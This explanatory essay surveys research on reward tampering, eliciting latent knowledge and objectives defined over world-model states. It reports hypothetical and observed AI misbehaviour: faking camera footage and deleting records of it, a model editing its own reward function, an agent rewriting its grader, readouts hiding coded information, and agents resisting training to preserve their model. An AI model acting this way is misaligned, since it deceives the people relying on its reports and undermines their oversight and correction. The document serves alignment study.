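Christiano and colleagues test proposals through a game in which a builder suggests a training method and a breaker describes a possible world where it would produce the wrong readout. One such world defeats the method, however unlikely it is. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for proposals that survived all the counterexamples then known. Its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") reports 197 entries and $274,000 in awards.

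Installing more cameras, perhaps watching one another, makes people harder to fool, but both readouts still match every label. Christiano and colleagues think adding cameras is sensible but don't want to depend on it, since people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

Holding some sensors back looks more promising, but Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that training might simply produce a better human simulator. Suppose the predictor is trained to forecast only the camera, while the person who labels the cases also sees a seismograph. If thieves fake the video but their footsteps register on the seismograph, the person labels the case "no". A human simulator that relied on the video alone would answer "yes" and lose points. A better one would predict the readings of all the sensors and report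 what a person would infer from them. The AI might easily find out about the hidden sensors by noticing them or by reasoning from what people did in the past. The improved simulator would still give the wrong answer whenever tampering fooled every sensor.

People could also ask a model what a sensor *would have shown* if they had installed one. But the model would be trained only on data from real sensors, so it might treat the description of an imaginary one as just a strange entry in the dataset. And if the AI in the vault looks for sensors and tampers with any it finds, it would have tampered with that sensor too, so a false reading might be the correct prediction.

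Experiments after the event have a different weakness. An experiment that a second AI might suggest, such as X-raying the pedestal, can itself interfere with the sensors and produce convincing signs of tampering in an untouched room. People could try to allow for this by looking for the shortest experiment that turns up something suspicious. This assumes that real tampering takes fewer steps to expose than fake tampering takes to create. The Alignment Research Center describes a world in which that assumption fails. There, when an AI spends $10N + 100$ steps on tampering, exposing it takes $N$ steps. A simple attempt of 200 steps therefore takes 10 steps to expose. Tampering that took 3,100 steps takes 300 to expose, which is longer than a simple attempt from scratch, so the most heavily doctored room looks safer than an ordinary one.

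Labels would be more reliable if they came from someone who knew what had really happened. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label the case. Suppose the operator exploits a weakness in the camera's software that the observer doesn't think to check, so the observer sees nothing wrong. A readout that imitates the observer would get the case wrong, but one that imitates an ideally thorough observer, who checks every weakness a person could think of, would get it right. Even that readout would miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

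AI assistants could teach people some of that physics. But training an assistant that could explain everything the predictor had learned might take far more computing power than training the predictor did, and the readout could imitate a person helped by whatever assistants there was enough computing power to train.

Each of these methods forces the human simulator to imitate a better-informed person, but none supplies cases that people label correctly and even the best such simulator gets wrong. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center therefore suspects that better data will not be enough and that training must also take account of how the readout works internally.

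### Penalties on complexity and computation

Since both readouts answer the training questions perfectly, even a small additional penalty would decide between them. Training would then minimize

$$L(R) + \lambda\, C(R)$$

where $C(R)$ is the complexity of the readout and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A human simulator has to contain a model of everything a person understands about the world. A direct translator for one question only has to locate one fact in the predictor, which sounds much simpler.

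Whether the translator is simpler than the human simulator depends on how the predictor represents the world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human simulator takes 50 units to specify with any predictor. The translator might take 5 units if the predictor represents whole objects, 30 if it represents molecules and 200 if it represents quantum fields. The number rises because the translator has to reconstruct "diamond" from ever smaller parts. The complexity penalty therefore selects the human simulator only in the last case. Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example is unrealistic, but note that the inner workings of existing neural networks already look complicated enough to make translation difficult.

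A penalty on *computation time* does somewhat better. The human simulator has to infer its answers from the footage, while the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, and this advantage may grow as predictors get larger. To defeat the proposal, the breaker has to assume that the training questions require only fairly easy reasoning. Questions that involve breaking a cipher would be hard for the human simulator, but they might be just as hard for the predictor, in which case the translator couldn't answer them either. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that honest translation would be the fastest strategy for some cleverly chosen set of questions, and they found this more hopeful than anything they had considered up to that point.

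Another penalty is based on the order in which the predictor computes things. The human simulator uses the finished footage, which is computed last, while the translator uses only the diamond's location, which is computed earlier. Training could therefore penalize a readout for how much of the predictor's computation it uses. This would favor the wrong readout if an expert robber first rigged the camera to show the diamond permanently and then decided whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor has enough information to determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but determining whether it really is safe takes more computation. A readout that stops at that point gets a smaller penalty and reports that the diamond is safe, even if the robber then steals it.

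### Telling apart worlds with identical footage

Some contestants proposed using the difference between the readouts directly. If two worlds produce the same footage but the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other, the human simulator gives the same answer in both, while the direct translator gives different answers. Training could therefore reward readouts whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes but the footage doesn't.

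A human simulator can collect this reward by answering at random. Suppose a person who saw the footage would put the chance of an undetected theft at 5%. The readout can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random digits and answer "no" 5% of the time. Its answers then differ between worlds with identical footage, but they are unrelated to where the diamond is.

A stronger version of the proposal rewards only *useful* variation. A second AI tries to work out the predictor's internal state from the answers, so random answers receive little reward. The readout could still pass on information in code, for example through its choice of words. If people strip out differences in wording and insist on consistent answers, the readout could hide the code in facts that the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes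 to proposals that only this last counterexample could defeat, because it requires the further pessimistic assumption that the readout can find such a code without too much computation.

Sam Marks won a prize for an idea about continuity. Suppose a thief covers the camera with a screen showing a film of the diamond. On successive attempts the screen goes up in one second, half a second, a quarter of a second, until it goes up between two frames. The world hardly changes from one attempt to the next, and the direct translator keeps answering "no" when asked whether the diamond is still there. The human simulator suddenly switches to "yes" when the screen becomes too fast for the camera, so a penalty on sudden switches would count against the human simulator.

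To apply the penalty, however, developers need to measure how much the world has changed, and the most straightforward measure is the change in the predictor's internal state. If the predictor describes the world in something like sentences, inserting the word "not" changes its state only slightly but greatly changes the meaning. The direct translator would then switch suddenly too.

### Possible failures and likely failures

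These counterexamples show that the proposals can fail, but not that failure is likely. The Alignment Research Center says it has not estimated any probabilities, and it wrote in its contest rules that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". Contestants had to make their methods work in a world that was unfavourable in many ways at once, with a predictor far larger than any human model of the world, a translation of unlimited complexity, and tampering that no later experiment could reveal. A real case might have few of these features.

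Christiano and colleagues study the worst case because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. Studying it also lets them test many ideas on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment. However, they may reject methods that would work on every system anyone actually builds. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%.

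The tie in the training loss arises whenever people label only cases they can judge correctly from what they see, even if none of these pessimistic assumptions hold. The network and the training procedure determine which readout training produces, so researchers have to examine real models to find out, for instance with probes (small readouts trained on a network's internal activity) or with methods that flag good readings with unusual causes.

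### Yudkowsky on pointing at the environment

The same uncertainty affects the goals of a trained system as a whole. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI lists it among the central difficulties of alignment in *AGI ruin* (2022). He writes that no one knows how to use loss functions, sensory inputs or rewards to make a system care about particular things in its environment rather than "relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward".

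His best argument is about the world and applies to any optimizer. Nobody knows how to score a webcam's picture so that every world that produces a high-scoring picture is safe for the people outside the webcam's view. Whatever scoring function designers choose, some disastrous world would also produce a high-scoring picture, and a powerful enough optimizer would look for a way to produce such a picture and keep control of it. The replayed footage in the care assistant's case is a modest example.

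Yudkowsky also argues that training corrects false beliefs much more reliably than wrong goals. False beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which increase the loss, but a wrong goal that happens to match the training signal doesn't increase the loss until circumstances change. In the vault, a predictor that was badly mistaken about diamonds would eventually predict the footage incorrectly, but training never penalizes the human simulator for reporting what a human would believe instead of what is true.

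The argument is weakest in its step from the training signal to the goal, because a signal that depends only on observations need not produce a goal that is only about observations. Yudkowsky allows that a system might come to care about its environment by accident, and that people partly do. Elsewhere in the same list, he argues that training on an exact loss function does not produce a system that pursues that loss. He points out that evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people don't explicitly pursue it. By that reasoning, a system trained on sense data might not end up pursuing sense data either. The weaker claim that remains is that designers cannot choose what a system's goal will be about, which would still be a serious problem.

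### Turner on what reward does

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who publishes as TurnTrout, rejects the assumption that a trained system will want its reward. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) deals with policy-gradient methods, which make a network more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the network's parameters $\theta$ by

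$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ is a step size. The reward only determines how far the parameters move. Doubling it doubles the change, but the network doesn't have to represent the reward or aim for more of it.

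Turner imagines an AI that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a reward button. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as those for recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the AI becomes capable enough to realize that it could press the button itself. It judges that plan by its current goals, and pressing the button doesn't put any rubbish away. Doing so would also train the AI to press the button again, so even less rubbish would reach the bin. An AI that cares about putting rubbish away therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks most people avoid wireheading for a similar reason, because they care about other things and don't want to stop caring about them.

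People also provide Turner's best evidence that learning from reward can produce goals about the world. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, summarizes an account he developed with Quintin Pope. When a friend smiles, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend. After many such events, the friendship itself influences the person's decisions. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Turner argues that we can learn more about AI from this process than from evolution, because it has happened billions of times and, like AI training, adjusts a single learner step by step. He adds that nobody knows how to make a trained system care about its sense data, either.

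The human evidence is mixed, though. In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. People do come to care about their friends, which is a counterexample to the claim that reward can only produce goals about sensations. But no designer selected that goal for them, so their example doesn't provide the method that Yudkowsky says is missing. Turner agrees that nobody knows how to reliably make superintelligent agents learn human-compatible values.

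In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner sketches a method for giving an AI a simpler goal, diamonds. He would start with a large pretrained model that already has a concept of diamonds, train it to imitate people, some of whom are walking towards diamonds because they want them, and then fine-tune it with a policy-gradient method. By Turner's later account, the researcher John Wentworth objected that he hadn't explained why the AI wouldn't find some unintended way to satisfy the training signal.

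Turner's own reasoning makes that objection hard to dismiss. He points out that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a training maze is the only red object, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking the goal. Similarly, if a person presses the button whenever a room *looks* tidy, training favours making rooms look tidy as much as tidying them. A robot that had learned to care about looks would not care about the button, so Turner's argument about the button would not apply to it, but it might well hide the rubbish under the sofa. Even if reward never becomes the goal, training does not determine whether the robot will care about the state of the room or its appearance.

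Turner's argument also depends on the type of system. He accepts that AIXI would wirehead, because it explicitly chooses plans by their predicted reward, and he suspects that whether a system does this depends on how much it searches when it acts. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports the writer Gwern's broader objection that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The SmartVault's planner resembles AIXI because its designers built it to search for footage that people would approve of. It therefore optimizes predicted observations, whatever values training might have produced in a different kind of system.

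### What the experiments can distinguish

In a follow-up essay, Turner withdrew his 2022 argument that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before a system had learned anything about reward. A language model has already been trained on text about reward by the time reinforcement learning begins, so it may already produce thoughts about getting reward, which training can then strengthen. Turner also suggests that models may have learned the stereotype that smart AIs pursue reward, and may come to act on it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't make reward a system's main goal.

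Turner's evidence comes from Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which researchers tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%. That is good evidence against a strong and general drive to seize the reward. It is weaker evidence against goals concerning appearances, since a model with such a goal could mislead the person who assigns the reward without modifying the reward function.

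Turner classes nearly all the cheating observed in language models as *specification gaming*, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well without pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. The agent experiments of 2025 and 2026 partly support him. Specific rules could stop the fabrication that Matter studied, and the models that Roth and colleagues tested did not cheat consistently across settings. The METR agent is harder to fit into Turner's category because it rewrote the function that judged its work. But these experiments tested finished models, and the scores were not the rewards used to train them.

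Turner has said that his prediction would be proved wrong if researchers showed that a system, when it must choose between getting more reward and completing the task, chooses the reward in over 70% of cases across diverse tasks. The system would have to influence the reward signal itself, and the behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that encourage it. Turner counts deceiving whoever assigns the reward as influencing the signal, so a robot that cared only about making rooms look tidy might also meet these criteria. An experimenter could test whether the robot wanted reward or tidy-looking rooms by switching off the rewards and making sure that the robot knew. A robot that wanted reward would then have no reason to hide the rubbish, but one that cared about appearances would keep pushing it under the sofa.

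## Defining the objective over the state of a learned model

Nobody knows how to choose the goal that training will produce, but designers who build an explicit planner write its objective themselves. They could make that objective score plans by what the world model predicts about the resident instead of about the camera. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) worked out an objective of this kind in response to Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

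### From history to model, and from model to utility

Hibbard began with his own motives. He couldn't see his dogs as he wrote, but he couldn't hear them either, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen. From this he judged that they were reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs, and his observations mattered because he could use them to infer how the dogs were.

His agent does the same in two steps. It first infers a model from its history $h$ of actions and observations, by choosing the program that best explains them:

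$$\lambda(h) = \operatorname{argmax}_q\; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ would produce those observations in response to those actions, and $\rho(q)$ is a prior weight that favours short programs. The chosen program, $q_0$, has internal states that the agent never observes. In the second step, the agent computes utility from those states:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

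where $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the resident is well, and utility is 1 when she is well and 0 otherwise, then $u(h)$ is 0.9, whatever the camera shows.

The designers must write the utility function before the model exists, so they cannot refer to the model's variables by name. Hibbard has them write a *specification* instead, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", with photographs and a description of John Smith. The agent first learns about its environment for a period. An algorithm then looks for structures in the learned model that match the specification, and the agent switches to the utility function defined on those structures. If nothing matches, the agent fails or continues exploring.

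Hibbard assumes that such a matching algorithm exists but does not supply one. Designers of a chess program don't need it, since they can program the complete model in advance. Designers who know nothing about the environment cannot write a specification at all. A real household falls between these cases, and the proposal depends heavily on the missing algorithm there.

### A guessing game with a delusion box

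Hibbard's first example has three hidden variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each either 0 or 1. They change according to the rules

$$s_t = r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The first rule holds with probability 0.99 at each step, and otherwise $s$ takes the opposite value. The agent observes $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. It also has a delusion box, a switch that replaces both observations with any values it likes. It receives a utility of 1 whenever its guess matches $r$, which the designers specify as the variable that the agent does not observe.

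The agent can work out that such a variable exists. With the box off and no random flips, the two observations repeat a cycle of seven pairs: 10, 00, 11, 10, 11, 01, 01. The pair 10 leads once to 00 and once to 11, so something unseen must determine what comes next. If the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually picks up at the point it would have reached anyway. The variables behind the observations must therefore have kept changing while the agent couldn't see them. Experimenting with the box helps the agent distinguish the state from its observations.

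Hibbard wrote a short program to test 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. He argues that the agent would very likely learn those rules, but he doesn't prove it, since a long run of coincidences could always suggest a different model.

Once the agent knows the rules, it can guess $r$ perfectly as long as the box is off, because $r$ always equals the $s$ it saw one step earlier. With the box on, it has to calculate $s$ from the rules, and it misses any random flips. Under Hibbard's rules, its guess is right with probability 0.99 after one unseen step, about 0.96 after seven, 0.72 after 70 and almost 0.5 after 700. Faking the observations doesn't change $r$, so turning the box on has no benefit to offset the lost accuracy, and the agent leaves it off.

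In the second example, utility depends on a variable that the agent does observe. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random one, and the agent tries to predict the next value. It can be sure of three predictions in four and has an even chance of getting the fourth right, so it averages (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it leaves the box on, its average falls to 0.5. A utility function that rewarded matching the *observation* would instead favor leaving the box on, because the agent could make the box display whatever it had guessed.

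| What the prediction has to match | Average utility, box off | Average utility, box on |
|---|---|---|
| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The variable behind the observation | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Hibbard gives the figures in the second row, and those in the first follow from the same rules.

### When accurate sensors stop mattering

Hibbard concludes from these examples that an agent with a model-based utility function has to keep observing, because it needs good estimates of the hidden state. He adds that it would not need to in a deterministic world. If the first rule held with probability 1, an agent that had worked out the state once could predict $r$ forever, and its guesses would be just as good with the box on.

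Such an agent would be indifferent to the box, since faked observations still earn it nothing. But any small advantage could then determine whether it uses the box. An assistant that could predict the resident's day perfectly might switch off the camera to save electricity, even if her daughter was relying on the same picture.

Randomness alone doesn't make observation worthwhile, either. If the agent received utility whenever $r$ was 1 but couldn't influence $r$, its expected utility would be the same with the box on or off, because it couldn't use what it saw. The care assistant needs an accurate camera because it would act differently if it knew that the resident had fallen. A model-based utility function therefore gives an agent reason to protect a sensor only while the sensor would help resolve an uncertainty that affects what the agent does.

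Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove that a broad class of agents would avoid deluding themselves. In the first example, the agent's actions do not affect the hidden variables. The example therefore shows why an agent might keep its sensors accurate, but it cannot show that the agent would do useful work.

### Rewards based on histories and beliefs

Everitt and colleagues set out more general conditions for two kinds of reward that could prevent input tampering. The first is a *history-based* reward, computed from the complete record of the agent's observations and actions:

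$$R_t = R(O_1, A_1, \dots, O_t, A_t)$$

Their Claim 7 is that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, a history-based reward function exists that avoids the tampering problem. The function rewards the agent as long as its history matches that policy. In the grid with the fake diamonds, it would reward only the short route to the goal area that avoids the fake-diamond tile. An agent that went to that tile would depart from the policy and lose its reward, however many diamonds it then saw.

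Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this claim establishes very little in practice. If designers could write out the right policy, they would program it directly. They want a reward function that recognises success even when the agent reaches it in a way they hadn't thought of, and the claim does not tell them how to build one. History-based rewards also don't stop an agent from editing the scoring program, because the original program cannot penalise the agent after being replaced.

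The second kind, which follows Hibbard, is a *belief-based* reward function, $R(B_t)$, which takes the agent's belief state as its input. The agent uses observations only to keep its beliefs accurate. Everitt and colleagues conclude that this approach can solve the problem under certain conditions.

The belief state first has to represent progress on the task, which it cannot do if the history contains too little information. Training a model to predict observations also rewards it only for representing what might affect some future observation. The real diamond's location in the diamond grid meets this condition because the agent can remove the fake diamonds from its lens, and what it sees then depends on where the real diamond is. A good predictor therefore has to keep track of it. If the care assistant installed a replay that nobody could ever remove, and had no other source of information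 about the resident, training its model to predict the camera's picture would not reward the model for keeping track of her.

The reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly. If it assigns high reward to some unusual belief state that doesn't represent success, the agent can earn reward by getting into that state. The agent would still be exploiting an error in how the reward function interprets its input, even though it would no longer be deceiving a camera.

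### State-based utilities as functions of history

A belief state summarizes the history, so it cannot contain any information that the history lacks. Everitt and colleagues point out that a history-based reward can therefore capture any task that a belief-based reward can. The same reasoning applies to any utility over states. Suppose that people give each state a value $V(s)$, and define a function of the history by

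$$U(h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\,V(s)$$

where $h$ includes the agent's actions as well as its observations. For every plan $\pi$,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,U(h) = \sum_s P(s \mid \pi)\,V(s)$$

The right-hand side is the state-based objective, so an agent that maximizes $U$ would make the same choices as one that maximizes $V$. People can easily miss this when they contrast agents that care about the world with agents that care about their inputs.

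The equation depends on including the actions. In the household example, the same reading means different things after different plans.

| Plan | Chance of a "well" reading | Resident is well, given "well" | Resident is well, given "not well" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest care | 0.875 | 0.977 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Dressing up the scene | 0.932 | 0.421 | 0.118 | 0.40 |
| Replaying old footage | 0.990 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

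A function of the complete history can give a "well" reading a score of 0.977 after honest care and 0.30 after a replay. Averaged over the possible readings, its scores equal the true probabilities in the last column, so it ranks the plans correctly. A function of the reading alone must give "well" the same score in every row. If that score is higher than the score for "not well", the replay ranks first. If it is lower, honest care ranks first among the three plans, but the assistant would score even higher by neglecting the resident in front of a working camera.

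The deciding factor is therefore whether the score accounts for how the reading was produced. Hibbard reached the same conclusion from his first example, noting that if actions had no role in $u(h)$, the agent could not take into account its own inability to observe the environment when it compared possible futures.

In principle, a program could do this without direct access to the world model, using only the camera's readings and a log of the assistant's actions. But it would have to determine what every action does to the camera, which is easy if the log records "play yesterday's video" but difficult if it records a software update that happens to freeze the picture. To calculate $P(s \mid h)$ in such cases, the program would need a world model of its own.

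### Scoring by present or future beliefs

An agent that scores plans by its beliefs also has to use the right beliefs. Suppose the assistant scores a plan by how confident it expects to be tomorrow that the resident is well. It could replay old footage and delete its record of doing so. Tomorrow it would then interpret the readings as though it had provided honest care, and its average confidence would be 0.97, the same as that of the daughter who didn't know about the replay. If it actually provided the care, its average confidence would be only 0.90. The assistant's present model, which includes the deletion, gives a probability of 0.30 that the resident will be well under the replay plan.

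If the assistant keeps its memory and its model, the two ways of scoring give the same result, because its future beliefs average out to its present prediction. They differ when a plan would damage the memory or model that produces those beliefs. The planner should therefore score a plan by the probability its *present* model assigns to the resident being well, and treat its future beliefs as another thing the plan might corrupt.

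In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) draws a parallel with people. He avoids methamphetamine because he judges the prospect of addiction by what he values now, which resembles Turner's explanation of why people avoid wireheading. Hibbard adds that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

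An agent that can rewrite its own decision rule could also change its values. In the 2012 paper, Hibbard proves that such an agent will keep its rule if the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and if the agent discounts future utility at a constant rate and changes the rule only for a strict improvement. The agent judges any replacement by its present utility function, and its present rule already picks the best available action under that function, so no replacement can score higher. The result applies to every utility function, so an agent with a bad one, such as one that values good camera readings, would keep it too.

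Changes to the predictive model cause a subtler problem. Everitt and colleagues imagine a model that represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and then, after an update, as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function based on the old representation would now encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed.

Everitt and colleagues' Claim 8 is that an agent that foresees an update to its predictive model may have an instrumental goal to preserve that model. It might then resist further training even if the training would correct its mistakes. Their Claim 9 is that an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its model if it plans as though its present model will choose all its future actions. People can then update the model without the agent resisting.

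Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption would fail if people regularly inspected the model and acted on what they found. The agent might then have a reason to influence what its model represents.

An agent that scores plans with its present model can still learn. In Hibbard's account, the agent looks forward with its present model to choose an action, but improves the model by looking back at how well different models explain its history. The agent cannot use its present model to determine which better model it should switch to.

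Dewey proposed an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and updates its probabilities as it gathers evidence. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, this agent judges each possible future by the probabilities it would assign to the utility functions if that future came about. This lets it plan to find out what people want. But if its updating rule treats whatever people tell it as true, the agent could make its task easier by getting them to ask for something simple. The rule would have to account for how the agent obtained the answer, just as the score for a camera reading has to account for how the reading came about.

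The term *observation-utility maximizer* has two meanings. Everitt and colleagues note that Dewey used it for an agent that maximizes a function of its complete history. Demski and Garrabrant, who write about agents that are part of their own environment, use it for an agent that evaluates predicted outcomes with its present utility function instead of predicting a future reward signal. An agent of the second kind has no reason to tamper with the device that issues its rewards, because its present utility function would give such a plan a low score. But protecting the evaluator does not ensure that it evaluates the right thing. The planner in the SmartVault uses a fixed evaluator to score predicted footage, and it can still choose a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake that looks the same on camera.

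### Rewards that the agent never perceives

A utility over states can refer to something that no observation would reveal. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies agents that do not perceive their reward but can estimate it by an experiment, which may take substantial resources. People are often in this position. For example, someone who donates to a malaria charity rarely sees the person whose life the money saved.

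Some problems of this kind are impossible to learn. Suppose an agent has two actions, one of which earns 1 at every step while the other earns 0. The agent considers either action equally likely to be the good one, and it observes the same thing whatever it does, so experience can't help it learn which is better. Kosoy compares this to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to anything people could observe.

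Rewriting the utility as a function of history conceals the failure. *Regret*, a standard measure of learning, is the difference between the reward the agent receives and the reward it would have received if it had known the true environment from the start. With the original rewards, an informed agent receives 1 per step and the uninformed one averages 0.5, so the regret is 0.5 per step. After the rewriting, each action counts as 0.5, because that is its expected reward given the history. The informed agent can then do no better than the uninformed one, so the regret is zero. The agent behaves as before, but regret no longer measures the reward it loses by not knowing the environment.

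Kosoy's solution is to define states by their observable consequences. An *instrumental state* consists of the probabilities of everything the agent might observe after any sequence of actions it might take. If two conditions of the world give the same probabilities, they count as the same state and have the same reward. Kosoy proves that for every suitable reward function on these states, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward. The estimate is for the state when the experiment began, since the experiment may change the state.

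In one of Kosoy's illustrations, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. Sounds from the box give it only hints about what is happening inside. The agent can open a shutter to look, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. It can sometimes do this to test its methods, but it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time to have any paperclips. The agent earns its reward mainly when it cannot see what it has made, which would be impossible if the reward depended on current observations.

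An objective defined this way can reward the resident's wellbeing as long as some experiment, such as a visit from a nurse, would reveal it. But if the assistant tampered so thoroughly that nothing it could ever do would reveal how she was, her being well and her being unwell would become the same instrumental state and would have to receive the same reward.

Kosoy finds a related difficulty when the agent itself is destroyed. A robot bodyguard might have to block a bullet to save someone. If the robot receives only a single fixed signal after its destruction, the worlds where the person survives and where the person dies are the same instrumental state, so the robot has no reason to prefer the first.

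Designers could let the reward depend on the agent's history too, and so penalize the assistant for having installed the replay. Kosoy calls such rewards *semi-instrumental*. The agent may then need to remember its whole history to estimate them. They are also so flexible that it is easy to construct one that makes any given policy optimal. The reward function behind Everitt and colleagues' Claim 7 uses the same flexibility. If we know only that an agent maximizes some function of its history, we can therefore predict almost nothing about what it will do. A utility that depends only on the state constrains the agent's behavior much more.

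Kosoy also proves a limit on regret for agents that observe the state but do not know its reward. For example, a robot sorting gold and silver balls by weight can tell the metals apart but has to find out which is heavier. The agent alternates between ordinary work and experiments that estimate the reward. The proof assumes that the agent cannot make irreversible mistakes, so it would not apply to an assistant that could do the resident lasting harm.

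### Utilities for an ideal agent

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the rewards in AIXI with a utility function over histories of actions and observations. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is *continuous*, which means roughly that events in the very distant future can make only a very small difference to utility. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent earns $1 - 1/t$ for first pressing a button at step $t$, it earns 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100, so it can always do better by waiting one more step.

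Hibbard's utilities satisfy the continuity condition, because they lie between 0 and 1 and he discounts later steps. Wyeth and Hutter's theorem therefore implies that an ideal agent could have a well-defined objective of the kind Hibbard proposed. But a discounted count of "well" readings is also continuous, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer an objective about the resident to one about the camera.

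Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output after a finite number of steps, which leaves part of the probability unassigned. Researchers often interpret this missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for that interpretation, and suggest that it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance about what comes next.

The choice can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. If the end means death and no further reward, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3 and always taking the safe one is worth 1, so the agent chooses the safe action.

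Under the alternative interpretation, Wyeth and Hutter consider a pessimistic rule that fills the gap with the worst possible continuation. Rewards in this example are never lower than 1, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it despite the pessimism, because the rule's worst case does not include death. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that such pessimism is justified. Whichever interpretation designers choose, they have to decide what the utility function should count after the agent's observations stop. For the care assistant, it should presumably count the resident's wellbeing, since she will still need to eat after somebody switches the assistant off.

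## Finding the right variable inside a learned model

A state-based objective has to refer to a variable in the world model. Hibbard relied on a matching algorithm to find that variable, but he didn't supply the algorithm. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that it is hard even to say what such an algorithm should look for, because the things people value are variables in their own models of the world, and an AI's model may contain nothing that corresponds to them.

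### Values that depend on latent variables

Wentworth models a person as an ideal Bayesian agent. The person's world model is a graph of variables $X$ with causal links between them, and the person chooses the action $A$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(X) \mid do(A)\big]$$

where $u$ is the person's utility and $do(A)$ means that the person brings $A$ about. Eyes and ears deliver only light and sound, so trees, cars and other people's moods are all latent variables. The person's utility depends mostly on variables like these, and on their true values rather than on the person's estimates of them.

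In Wentworth's model, the person evaluates a variable only when they need it to answer a question, so they never work out most of these variables. A computer program can similarly define an infinite list and calculate only the entries it needs. If $u = \sum_i f(X_i)$ and a decision affects only $X_3$, the person can compare $f(X_3)$ under each option and ignore the rest of the sum. Someone can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without thinking about that stranger.

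Even unlimited data may not determine a latent variable's value. Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to engrave your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If the engraver left your name off, you might never find out, but you would still have wanted it there. Other variables may not correspond to anything real, as when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts.

Watching what people do doesn't reveal whether they care about states or observations either, because a utility over states can be rewritten as a function of observations and actions without changing any choice. The difference matters once an AI with different information acts on a person's behalf. The resident's daughter relaxes when the camera reads "well". If the care assistant concluded that she wanted that reading, it would have a reason to keep producing it even when the resident was unwell.

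An AI could ask people directly, but Wentworth describes how this can fail too. Suppose it asks them to rank possible worlds from pictures. People rank a world low if they notice mass graves in the news, so the AI may infer that they prefer killings that nobody reports. If it asks them to rank its actions instead, they have to predict the consequences, and some actions may not fit their model of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fit a premodern thinker's.

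An AI that uses the person's model inherits the person's mistakes, but if it uses its own more accurate model, it may have no definition of the variables the person cares about.

### Demski's clarifications and the objections

In a follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Abram Demski distinguishes the mismatch between two models from several related problems. People lack the processing power to evaluate their own values, their behaviour is compatible with many different values, and an AI that serves their values may try to change those values.

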